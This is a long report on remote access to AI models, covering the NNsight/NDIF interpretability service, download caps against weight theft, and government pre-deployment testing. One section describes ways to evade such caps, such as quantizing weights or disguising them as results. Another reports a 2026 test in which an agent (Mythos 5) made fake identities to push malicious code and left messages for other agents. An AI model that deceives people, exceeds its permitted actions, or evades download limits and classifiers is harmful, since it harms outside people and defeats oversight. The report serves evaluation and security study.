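The code describes one forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into scores for the next word-piece. Layer 16 contains 14,336 simple units called neurons, and the third line sets three of them to 10 at the end of the prompt. The fourth line picks the word-piece with the highest score, which changes from "truth" to "lie" when the three neurons are set to 10. One prompt isn't enough to show that these neurons represent falsehood in general, so a researcher would then try many prompts and other neurons.

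The experiment reaches the model and returns in six steps:

1. NNsight downloads a skeleton of the model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The skeleton lists the layers and their sizes but contains no weights, so it fits on any laptop.
2. The researcher writes the code. Nothing runs yet, though NNsight can catch many mistakes by checking that the sizes of the tensors (grids of numbers) match.
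3. NNsight packs up the experiment and sends it to NDIF with the researcher's API key, a code that identifies the account.
4. NDIF checks the key and puts the experiment in the queue for Llama 3.1 8B, which is already in memory. If a model is spread over many GPUs, each GPU receives the whole experiment but holds only a slice of the weights.
5. The model processes the prompt. At layer 16 the experiment changes the three neurons, and the later layers compute with the new values.
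6. NDIF stores the value marked with `.save()`, and the laptop downloads it.

NDIF discards unsaved values after the run. Saving is the main way for users to get data out, but the server also sends back the output of any `print` command as log messages, according to NNsight's guide. This second route would matter if the model were secret.

The published version of the example downloads the model's whole output to the laptop and picks the highest-scoring word there. Llama scores about 128,000 possible word-pieces at every position, so even this short prompt produces more than a megabyte of scores. Picking the word on the server instead reduces the download to a few bytes.

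### Experiments as graphs

In the original design, NNsight converted the researcher's program into an intervention graph, a list of operations and the connections between them. It sent the server this graph, rather than the program itself, as JSON, a plain-text data format.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define this by treating the model itself as a graph, C = (V, A, E). V is the set of values, A is the set of operations that the model performs on them, and E is the set of arrows between values and operations. An experiment adds a second graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′), with values and operations of its own. Two kinds of arrow join the graphs:

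- **Getters**, G ⊆ V × A′, carry values from the model into the experiment.
- **Setters**, S ⊆ V′ × A, carry values from the experiment back into the model.

In the example, a setter writes the number 10 into layer 16, and a getter reads the final scores. The combined graph can't contain a loop, so an edit can't depend on a value it affects. A researcher who wants to change layer 10 based on what happens in layer 20 has to run the model twice.

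The format also limited what outside researchers could make the server do. They could combine PyTorch's 217 basic tensor operations in any order, but they could not open a file or contact a website, because neither is a tensor operation. The allow-list designed for the Gemini test uses the same idea. This limit let NDIF do without the human reviewers that LinkedIn and Dailymotion relied on. Human review would have been impractical anyway because, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, a task may last only a fraction of a second.

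The graph also made it safer for many people to share one running model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this design with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that let researchers attach arbitrary code to a model on a remote cluster. They considered it unsafe to share a model when users could run arbitrary code, and each Garçon user needed a separate running copy. On NDIF, an edit affected only the run that included it, and researchers worked with a copy of the weights, so they could not alter the original.

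A graph can still use too much of the server's resources. For example, the server permits multiplying two enormous tensors, and a researcher could request this thousands of times. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that NDIF takes responsibility for fair use, but the tests they describe measured speed and did not cover resistance to abuse.

### From graphs to Python programs

NNsight has since moved to running the researcher's own code. The package page for version 0.8.4, released on 23 November 2026, describes the contents of a trace as "ordinary Python". According to the guide, the library extracts the code from the block, compiles it and runs it in a worker thread, separate from the model's. When the code requests a layer's output, the thread waits until the model has computed it. The model then pauses until the code requests another value or finishes.

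This lets a researcher write an ordinary `if` statement, such as one that steers the model only when a probe's score passes some threshold. In the graph design, Python processed the code before the model had produced any values, so the condition couldn't be evaluated. According to the guide, NNsight has supported ordinary `if` statements since version 0.5.

By January 2026 at the latest, NNsight was also sending programs to the server. That month, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026), NDIF's principal software engineer, submitted changes for version 0.5.16 that replaced bytecode with source code, according to an automated review of the changes. Bytecode is the compiled form of a Python program. It differs between versions of Python, so a researcher with one version could have trouble using a server with another. Source code avoids this because the server can compile it. It is also easier to inspect, if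 NDIF wants to check what people submit.

The change weakens the safety argument from 2024. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argued then that arbitrary code made it unsafe to share a model, and researchers now send something much closer to arbitrary code. Other controls must now provide the protection that the graph used to provide.

One of these is a list of permitted Python modules, the libraries that a program can load. NDIF added a section on this "whitelist" for remote runs to NNsight's technical documentation in January 2026. The list is a coarser control than a list of individual operations, such as the one designed for the Gemini test. NNsight version 0.5.16 added a function called `register`, which sends the researcher's own modules along with the experiment. This is useful for researchers who have their own helper code, but the server then has to restrict what those modules can do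 too.

A worker thread provides little containment because threads in one program share memory, so code in one thread may be able to reach another's data. Unpacking the request may also be risky. NNsight packs experiments with a relative of pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects, and opening a malicious pickle can run code before the experiment starts. The server would need to guard against this or unpack requests in an isolated environment.

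Outside code is usually run in a sandbox, which cuts a program off from the rest of the machine and the network. The guide's section on remote execution doesn't mention a sandbox or give limits on running time or memory. NDIF's published server code may impose all of these, so it is unclear whether they are in place. It is also unclear how the server separates users now that they send programs, because the published explanation of safe sharing depended on the graph.

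### What the controls protect

Anyone who accepts the licence for one of NDIF's models can download its weights from Hugging Face, so a user would gain nothing by extracting them from NDIF. NDIF therefore doesn't need to protect the models by limiting what leaves the server, and researchers can save raw activations, gradients or the weights themselves.

The controls protect the server and the people who share it. An intruder might use the GPUs for something else, or read other researchers' prompts and unpublished ideas. The worst outcome for science would probably be a lasting, unnoticed change to a shared model. If someone's edit to Llama 3.1 405B stayed in memory, everyone who used the model afterwards could publish wrong results. A careful researcher could catch such a change to the 8B model by repeating a few runs on their own computer, but few could do the same for the 405B model.

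Evaluators with private test questions would also have to trust NDIF, which receives and runs their experiments. NDIF has less reason to misuse the questions than a company whose own model is being tested, but its FAQ gives no retention period for prompts and results. An evaluator who wanted to keep questions from everyone else would need an enclave or their own machines.

### Who can use it, and on which models

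Registration is free. NDIF offers its computers to people in education and research who have an affiliation or collaborator in the United States, so a researcher in Berlin with a co-author in Boston would qualify. The *Remote Execution* guide for lmprobe, an independent tool that works with the service, says only users based in the country have access, but NDIF is the better authority on its own rule. The limit applies only to the shared computers. Anyone can install NNsight and use it on their own hardware, or set up a separate server with NDIF's code.

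Some developers, including Meta, ask people to accept a licence on Hugging Face before they download a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that NDIF inherits this restriction, because NNsight has to download the model's skeleton from Hugging Face before it can submit an experiment. But the skeleton isn't secret, and someone could probably get one elsewhere. Unless NDIF also checks permissions on its server, the restriction will do little to stop people who try to get around it.

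NDIF's *Get Started* mentions several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and refers users to a status page for the full list. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator called FLUX.1-Schnell. Researchers can also ask the service to load other open models, including checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model from earlier in its training. Checkpoints let researchers study when a behaviour first appeared.

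Memory limits how many large models can run at once. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200s and six machines with four A40s each, or 32 GPUs in total. The eight H200s together have 1,128 gigabytes of memory. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 671 at one byte per weight, so the machine can't hold both at once. This is probably why NDIF labels the 8B and 70B Llama models "hot" and labels Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 "warm", which presumably means users have to wait for them to load.

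### What researchers can do with it

NDIF supports most methods for studying a model's internals while it runs. Researchers can record activations, steer the model, take gradients and decode a middle layer to see which word the model would predict at that point. They can also change weights for an experiment and write training loops. Support for training was still partly planned when the team described the project to PyTorch's developers in *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*. At the time, one of the project's first users was forcing a handful of neurons in Llama 2 7B to activate, much as in the later example with "truth" and "lie".

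Activation patching shows why it helps to run the code next to the model. The researcher copies an activation from one run into another to find out what information it carries. The guide gives an example that uses two athletes:

1. The model reads "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of", and the experiment keeps the activations of layer 5 at the last word.
2. The model reads "Shaquille O'Neal plays the sport of", and the experiment saves the predicted sport.
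3. The model reads the second prompt again, but this time the experiment replaces layer 5's activations at the last word with those from the first prompt, and saves the new prediction.

If the answer changes from basketball to soccer, the copied activations carried information about the sport. NNsight can send all three runs as one session, so they wait in the queue only once. The activations stay on the server, and the researcher downloads just two predicted words.

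Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared this arrangement with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run part of a model. Petals sends activations to the researcher's computer, which edits them and sends them back. The two systems were about equally fast when researchers only ran the model, but NDIF was much faster for patching. The team also compared NDIF with running a model on a dedicated machine. NDIF was faster overall for models with at least 3 billion parameters, because the time saved by not loading the model outweighed a roughly constant communication delay.

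NDIF doesn't have enough GPU memory to retrain a whole large model. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 6.5 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B, and all of NDIF's GPUs together have about 2.3 terabytes. A researcher could instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model. The fine-tuning that unlocked Cedar in the sandbagging game might be feasible this way, since Cedar had 70 billion parameters and the training used a single worked solution.

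Very large batches of prompts are also awkward, because they hold up everyone else in the queue. A team with its own GPUs might prefer *vLLM-Lens*, which its developers measured as 8 to 44 times faster than existing tools on a single GPU. However, they consider NNsight more flexible and expected a planned version of it to close the speed gap.

NDIF reports more than 110 published papers, including some at the leading machine-learning conferences. The figure covers both NDIF and the NNsight library, which some of the researchers may have used only on their own machines. It is good evidence that people find the software useful, but it doesn't show how many studies needed the shared computers or how many examined the largest models.

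### Bau's proposal for closed models

David Bau, who directs NDIF, wants the same approach to cover models whose weights are secret. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) presents it as a middle way between keeping a model closed, which prevents independent researchers from studying how it works, and releasing its weights, which the company can never recall. This happened with the image generator Stable Diffusion, which people used to make sexual images of children. If researchers could experiment on a model without holding a copy, the company could still withdraw or update it.

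His memo describes a network of hosts, some with technical safeguards against theft and some trusted because they don't compete with anyone. The Science Foundation's service would be the first neutral host. Bau thinks neutrality would also help businesses that adapt large models for their own products, because they don't want to show their training data to a developer that might become a rival.

Under the safeguard described in a footnote, users would sign contracts that forbid them to extract the weights, and the host would limit how much data they could download. Bau argues that a low limit is practical because researchers can do the full range of legitimate work on the server and download very little. Even if all users combined their download limits, stealing a very large model would then take many months or years, and an attentive host would notice. He doesn't propose a figure for the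 limit.

### What 10 gigabytes a day would allow

Llama 3.1 405B is an open model large enough to stand in for a closed one. If the host limited downloads to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 81 days to copy the model's 810 gigabytes of weights.

The model has 126 layers, and each passes on 16,384 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the activations of all layers come to

126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.1 megabytes per token

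After about 196,000 tokens, a researcher who saved everything would have downloaded more data than the weights contain. A million tokens would produce about 4.1 terabytes.

Many studies need far less data. To train a probe, a researcher might record one layer's activations at the last token of 10,000 prompts. At 16,384 values of 2 bytes each per prompt, that comes to about 0.33 gigabytes.

| Download | Size | Time at 10 GB a day |
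|---|---|---|
| All weights | 810 GB | 81 days |
| All layers, 1 million tokens | 4,100 GB | More than a year |
| One layer, 1 million tokens | 33 GB | A little over 3 days |
| One layer, last token of 10,000 prompts | 0.33 GB | Less than an hour |
| One probe score per token, 1 million tokens | 0.002 GB | Less than a minute |

The cap would therefore block quick theft and stop researchers from saving everything for later, but it would barely affect steering, patching and most probing. Bau's claim about legitimate work is right for these methods, as long as researchers know in advance what they want to measure. The lmprobe tool instead downloads activations once and stores them on the researcher's computer, so that later analyses don't need NDIF. Under the cap, its users could still do this for one layer and a few thousand prompts, but not for every layer and every token.

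Some methods would need more computing power on the server. Training a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to break activations down into simpler features, can take a billion tokens. For a single layer of Llama 3.1 405B, the activations for that many tokens would fill 33 terabytes, which would take nine years to download at 10 gigabytes a day. The researcher would therefore have to train the autoencoder where the model runs, on GPUs supplied by the host.

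Like the limit on an enclave's exit, the cap would have to apply to all users' combined downloads, or 81 people could together copy the model in a day. Bau's standard counts them this way. For the theft of Llama 3.1 405B to take a year, the host could release only 2.2 gigabytes a day in total. Divided among 100 active researchers, that is 22 megabytes each a day, and downloading the data for the modest probing study in the table would take 15 days.

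Researchers could avoid most of that wait by training the probe on the server. A simple probe for this model has one weight for each of the 16,384 numbers in a layer's output, so it is only 33 kilobytes. A tight cap shared by all researchers is therefore workable, but only for those willing to give up browsing raw activations.

### Ways around the cap

A thief could run code on the server to round each weight to four bits before downloading it, which usually leaves a language model working nearly as well. The file would shrink to about 203 gigabytes, and the download would take 20 days instead of 81. To keep it at 81 days, the host would have to lower the cap to 2.5 gigabytes.

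The ten-gigabyte download cap also barely slows down a rival that trains an imitation on the model's answers. At four bytes per token, it allows roughly 2.5 billion tokens, more than most imitators would need. The cost of generating the text would limit them more than the cap does.

Hiding the weights from outside code would be difficult. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, NNsight gives researchers access to model parameters. NDIF requires users to work with a copy of the weights, which protects the original from damage but doesn't keep the weights secret. Anyone hosting closed models could forbid users to save weights directly, but a thief could still disguise them as experimental results, so the host would have to count every byte of output, including printed text.

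Counting only works if everything leaves through exits that the host monitors. When Bau wrote his memo in July 2024, researchers sent experiments as graphs of tensor operations, which have no obvious way to open a network connection. A Python program might be able to open one, so the proposal now depends more heavily on a sandbox. A host could go back to graphs for closed models, but researchers would lose some flexibility. It could also follow Garçon and give each evaluator a separate copy of the model on an isolated machine. That would protect users from one another, but each copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need most of the memory of eight H200s.

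Detecting a thief depends on how much honest researchers download. If they typically take a third of a gigabyte for a whole study, an account that takes 10 gigabytes every day for weeks will stand out, but if many of them use their full allowance, the thief will look like everyone else. The thief could also download slowly, but at 1 gigabyte a day the theft would take more than two years, by which time the model might not be worth much.

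Finally, a cap on users does not protect against people who break into the host. If NDIF hosted a closed model, the company would have to send its weights to a university supercomputer, and their safety would partly depend on that facility's staff and security. If the company ran NDIF's software on its own servers, it would keep the weights, but researchers would have to submit their prompts and code to the company whose model they were studying.

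## Government institutes testing models before release

Government institutes generally seem to have tested closed models on the developers' own servers. Developers give the institutes access before public release, relying on agreements, security rules and trust, without enclaves or privacy budgets.

The two best-known programmes belong to the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

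### What the agreements reveal

In August 2024 the US institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, and provide for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. NIST did not announce what its staff had to keep secret, how they would protect what they received, or who would decide what to publish.

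In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies those as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds some detail about the tests. Developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can measure what a model can do even where the public version would refuse. Staff from elsewhere in the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

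The UK AI Security Institute has no legal right to demand access to a model, and it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the institute tests models before and after deployment and uses its findings in its dealings with AI companies, national security bodies and foreign counterparts. The institute has published more about its own security than about its obligations to developers, mostly in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year.

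| Subject | What the US institute has announced | What the UK institute has announced |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Before and after release, by voluntary arrangement |
| Confidentiality | No terms | Government rules for commercially sensitive information, plus its own measures |
| Security | Classified testing is possible | Penetration tests, restricted groups, code names |
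| Publication | No terms | No terms, though it has published many results |

### Hosted models and named lists

Developers seem to protect the weights mainly by not giving them to the institutes. The UK institute asks for an API through which it can fine-tune a model, and for the ability to turn safeguards on and off. It would have little need to ask for either if its staff already had the weights on their own machines. A careless or dishonest tester could still reveal what a model can do or when it will be released, but couldn't leak the weights.

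The institute's own controls are meant to prevent such disclosures. It divides its staff into groups, each with a list of named members, and gives each group only the information it needs. It also uses two sets of code names, one for the AI companies and one for individual pre-deployment tests. Someone outside the testing team who sees a message about a test should not be able to tell whose model it is or which release it concerns. Security specialists regularly try to break into the institute's systems to find weaknesses.

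These measures also protect hazardous findings, but they are all conventional and depend on staff following them. The institute doesn't mention an allow-list, an enclave or a cap on what testers can download from the developer.

The AI Security Institute's test questions have less protection. The institute says evaluators need to protect the integrity of their tests, for example through "non-logging guarantees", but it doesn't report that any developer has given it one. It also wants to tell companies enough about a test for them to trust the result, without revealing the whole method. The institute took part in the 2024 enclave trial but has not announced that it uses enclaves in its regular tests.

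The institute also aims to report its results to a company before the company deploys the model, giving it a chance to fix problems. It is unclear whether the company can then ask the institute to remove trade secrets, or to delay or drop a public report. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can have this sort of influence, and here they could decline to share their next model.

### Fitting a test into the weeks before launch

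Pre-deployment testing has a deadline, and the company sets it. The UK institute planned for this by dividing its tests into three tiers:

- **Tier 1** consists of automated tests. Running them takes a few days, and the whole process takes one to two weeks once the institute has checked the results and written a report.
- **Tier 2** adds manual work, such as devising new attacks on the safeguards and some probing by experts. The tests take one to two weeks.
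- **Tier 3** involves full-scale probing by experts and sometimes a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. The tests take several weeks.

A worrying result at one tier triggers testing at the next. If a developer provides a model two weeks before launch, the institute could finish Tier 1 and perhaps part of Tier 2, but Tier 3 would have to continue after release. A model that raises concern would therefore be the most likely to be released before the institute finished testing it. Only Tier 3 would clearly need the 20 working days in the EU's Code of Practice. The institute described the tiers as an ideal it was still working towards.

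To save time, the institute's staff fix the questions, scoring and planned analysis, and draft the report, before the model arrives. This also makes it harder to choose a flattering or alarming analysis after seeing the data. But they can't fully prepare the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance, because these depend on the model.

The institute also considered testing a proxy, an earlier model that resembles the one the company will release. That would allow more time, but the institute acknowledged that nobody had worked out how similar the two models must be. Further training can change how well safeguards hold up, so a result for the proxy might not apply to the released model.

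### The joint tests of late 2024

The first joint tests under the 2024 agreements covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The American and British institutes tested both models for biological knowledge, hacking ability, and skill at software and AI development, as well as testing Claude's safeguards. They used question sets, longer tasks in which the model worked as an agent, and attempts by experts to draw out harmful answers, all of which are possible with black-box access.

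The institutes published a long report on each model. The report on Claude appeared on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and the report on o1 on 18 December, about two weeks after its release. The companies could use the findings before launch, while the public had to wait for the reports. Both reports compared the new model with earlier ones and described testing time as limited. Testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most attempts.

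Neither test certified that the model was safe, and the AI Security Institute considers the science too immature for outside evaluators to do so. A low score shows only that the testers didn't get the model to perform well in the time they had. Detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, would take a different kind of test.

### Access to the safeguards in 2025

In 2025 the two institutes worked with Anthropic and OpenAI for longer periods to look for weaknesses in the systems that block misuse. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits "in-depth model access", including tools and details of safeguards that the companies had not made public. Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account alongside it that September.

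Much of this work concerned classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. An outsider whose request is refused can't easily tell whether the model refused it or a classifier blocked it. Anthropic therefore gave the institutes versions of its models with different levels of protection, from none to full, along with the classifiers' scores and internal documentation. The institutes tested successive versions of the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They could try an attack, see how close it had come to being blocked, and refine it.

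OpenAI's account covers ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and GPT-5. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report. The UK institute began its tests in May 2025 and focused on safeguards against biological misuse.

These tests are the best public evidence that deeper access makes a product safer, because the institutes found specific faults and the companies fixed them. However, most of the details come from the companies, which had more reason to publish the faults they had fixed than those that remained.

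The institutes also had unusually deep access to the safeguards around the models. A tester can learn something about a safeguard from a classifier's score, but almost nothing about the model's internal computation. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, the institutes had substantial information and a wide choice of model versions. They could have learned a great deal about how the safeguards failed without seeing any of the model's activations.

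### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran the year's best-documented test, a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an AI agent has to complete a hacking challenge. It ran seven models through them a total of 122 times, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026).

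In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. The institute found no evidence that the actions caused real harm.

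The institute had deliberately created some of the conditions for this. Its staff wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with the models, so they allowed internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers that detect hacking.

| Control | How the institute had set it up | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Virtual machines separated the agents from its other systems | No agent tried to break out |
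| Network limits | Agents had open internet access so that they could download tools | They reached GitHub, a file-transfer service and the Tor anonymity network |
| Developers' classifiers | Off | Nothing on the developers' side blocked the hacking |
| Monitoring | General security monitoring, not designed to follow a test as it ran | It raised the alarm on 28 July, and the behaviour had begun on 25 July |
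| Instructions | No explicit ban on using the internet against people | In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed |

After the alarm, staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The isolation worked as designed, but it protected the institute, not the outside world. Institutes and developers had mainly worried about what a tester might take from a model, but in this case the model acted on strangers who had never agreed to take part. The model may also have leaked parts of the test, since its public messages referred to the challenge.

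Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions occurred in about 9 of the 43 Mythos runs, or one in five, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, however, because later agents used what earlier ones had left online. The AI Security Institute says it doesn't know how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

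Anthropic and the institute later agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from a growing ability to recognise tests. Transcripts alone may not settle the question, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Researchers with white-box access could look for an internal signal of recognition, reduce it by steering and see whether the bad behaviour returned.

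The institute is now adding finer network limits and live monitoring that can block an action during a test. Its staff will have to justify internet access each time and check that the intended solution to each task works. It also planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

These precautions may make tests less realistic. A real attacker can use the whole internet, so a model limited to a few approved websites may seem less capable than it is. But an agent that needs to download a tool rarely needs to write to strangers, so the institute could probably remove most of the danger with little effect on the result.

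Anthropic was already offering Mythos 5 to selected customers by the time of the July runs, so these were not pre-release tests, although the institute used a different configuration from the one customers had. The institute also had early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, around the start of September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mentions both tests, although it calls the April model Mythos 5. A Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed that the institute had tested Astra before its public release but gave no details of the access, the time allowed or the findings.

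### No known access to activations or weights

Neither institute is publicly known to have received a closed model's weights or read its activations. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no such pilot by any evaluator. Later announcements by NIST and the UK institute describe models with fewer safeguards, but not access to their internals.

The UK institute didn't ask for such access in its early list of what evaluators need. It wanted a "helpful-only" version of each model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. It also wanted fine-tuning, safeguards that could be switched on and off, and regular technical discussions with the developer. Fine-tuning would give the institute grey-box access, and asking for it was sensible given how well it worked in the sandbagging game.

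The institute has since built up the expertise to do more. Its staff took part in that game and wrote vllm-lens, though both projects used open models. Lack of skill is therefore probably not why the institute hasn't done similar work on a closed model. It's unclear whether it has asked developers for access and, if so, how they replied.

How CAISI gets access to models for its classified tests is slightly less clear. It might connect a secure government network to a model that the developer hosts, or it might run a copy of the model on government computers. NIST has not said which. If a company has handed over a copy, the public might not learn of it.

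### The refusal of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Only vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences could use it, while its sister model, Fable 5.1, was available to anyone, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to give Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute for testing, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro reported that this was the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before its release.

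Anthropic at first gave no reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 from the institute. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company had not linked the decision to the institute's recent account of Mythos 5's fake identities, though the timing made it natural to suspect a connection. British officials worried instead about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, and Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the strongest models.

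On 24 September Politico reported a more likely explanation. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

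The two companies declined to comment on the request. In its launch announcement, Anthropic had said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. That wording fits the White House's account. The request seems to have covered other models too. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna among those affected. All three came out on 22 September.

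The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, around the time Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. This is harder to reconcile with a policy for every frontier model. American testers may have finished with Astra first, or the White House may have applied its policy unevenly. The Cabinet Office cited the Astra test in arguing that the institute's work was continuing and that the risks "do not stop at national borders".

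The dispute over the policy lasted a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, allowing American developers to share unreleased models with Britain again. The Straits Times carried the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the companies had not responded to it. It is unknown whether Anthropic then gave the institute Mythos 5.1.

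The White House's reason has some force, because a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws could threaten American systems if it leaked, and each additional tester adds another place it could leak from. But the UK institute had handled earlier models under the same arrangements, and hosted access would have kept the weights on Anthropic's servers. The official, as quoted, named no specific fault in British security. The episode also showed that the US government, a third party, could cut off the institute's access without changing any agreement the institute had signed, a weakness that better security could not fix.

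### American testing behind closed doors

While the US government was seeking to test models before release, it was also publishing less about how it tests them. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the National Cyber Director and the White House's science adviser about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. His letter, Budd (2026), *CAISI Letter*, came three and a half weeks after President Trump issued an executive order on AI and security.

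The order set up a voluntary review system and indicated that some benchmarks would remain confidential. By early August officials had finished a framework for the tests but had not released it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were unhappy with what they saw as an inconsistent approach to reviews.

The need to protect test questions doesn't justify keeping everything else secret. An institute can still publish which models it tested, how long it had to test them, what access it received and who could change the report. The joint reports of 2024 already disclosed some of this.

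CAISI has since become CAISSI. NIST's page for it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still promises voluntary agreements with developers and lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. Anyone can download that model, so the assessment doesn't show whether the center may still publish findings about closed American ones. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

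### Europe's power to demand access

Unlike the UK institute, the European Commission has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it do so when a company's documents don't show whether the company is obeying the law, or when it needs to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

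The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal.

| | UK institute | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | The developer's agreement | Law |
| Purpose | Measure capabilities, risks and safeguards | Check compliance or investigate serious risks |
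| Depth | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | API or other technical means, including source code |
| If the developer refuses | No penalty | Fine or restrictions on the model |

Article 92 doesn't mention activations or weights. "Other technical means" could plausibly cover an interface for reading activations, but a company might argue that the Commission could answer its question with shallower access. The Act binds officials and their experts to confidentiality, but that alone doesn't create a secure place to examine a model's internals. A European pilot like the one OpenMined and Pour Demain proposed could help provide one.

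The power is also weakest before a model reaches the EU market, when the institutes do much of their work, because the Act generally excludes research, testing and development at that stage. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations at its launch, so the Commission probably could not have demanded it either. Fines give Europe strong leverage over products that companies already sell to Europeans, but much less over those they are still preparing or choose not to sell there.

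Voluntary access can bring a level of cooperation that a legal order can't easily reproduce. In 2025 the companies shared prototypes and internal documents with the institutes and discussed results as they arrived. A company responding to an order might provide only what the order lists and have its lawyers answer every further question. But voluntary access can end whenever the company or its government changes its mind. A legal minimum that covered unreleased models, supplemented by voluntary cooperation, would avoid relying entirely on either.

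### CAISI's agreement with OpenMined

CAISI has also started to look at technical ways to protect both sides' secrets. In March 2026 it signed a cooperative research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as evaluating AI systems even when the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential. Reasons for confidentiality can include trade secrets, data protection and national security.

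The announcement's examples are milder than that list suggests. NIST mentions measuring how much AI improves workers' productivity, and expects the research to inform voluntary standards. A productivity study might use records that several employers can't share, much as the LinkedIn audit used data the researchers couldn't see. It would not necessarily involve an unreleased model or classified questions.

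The agreement is not known to have produced a test. The Gemini evaluation that summer used OpenMined's software, but AVERI and Singapore's institute conducted it. CAISI would be a more demanding user because it may have classified questions it can't show a company, and it receives models that companies can't show the public.

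## Private evaluators working under contract

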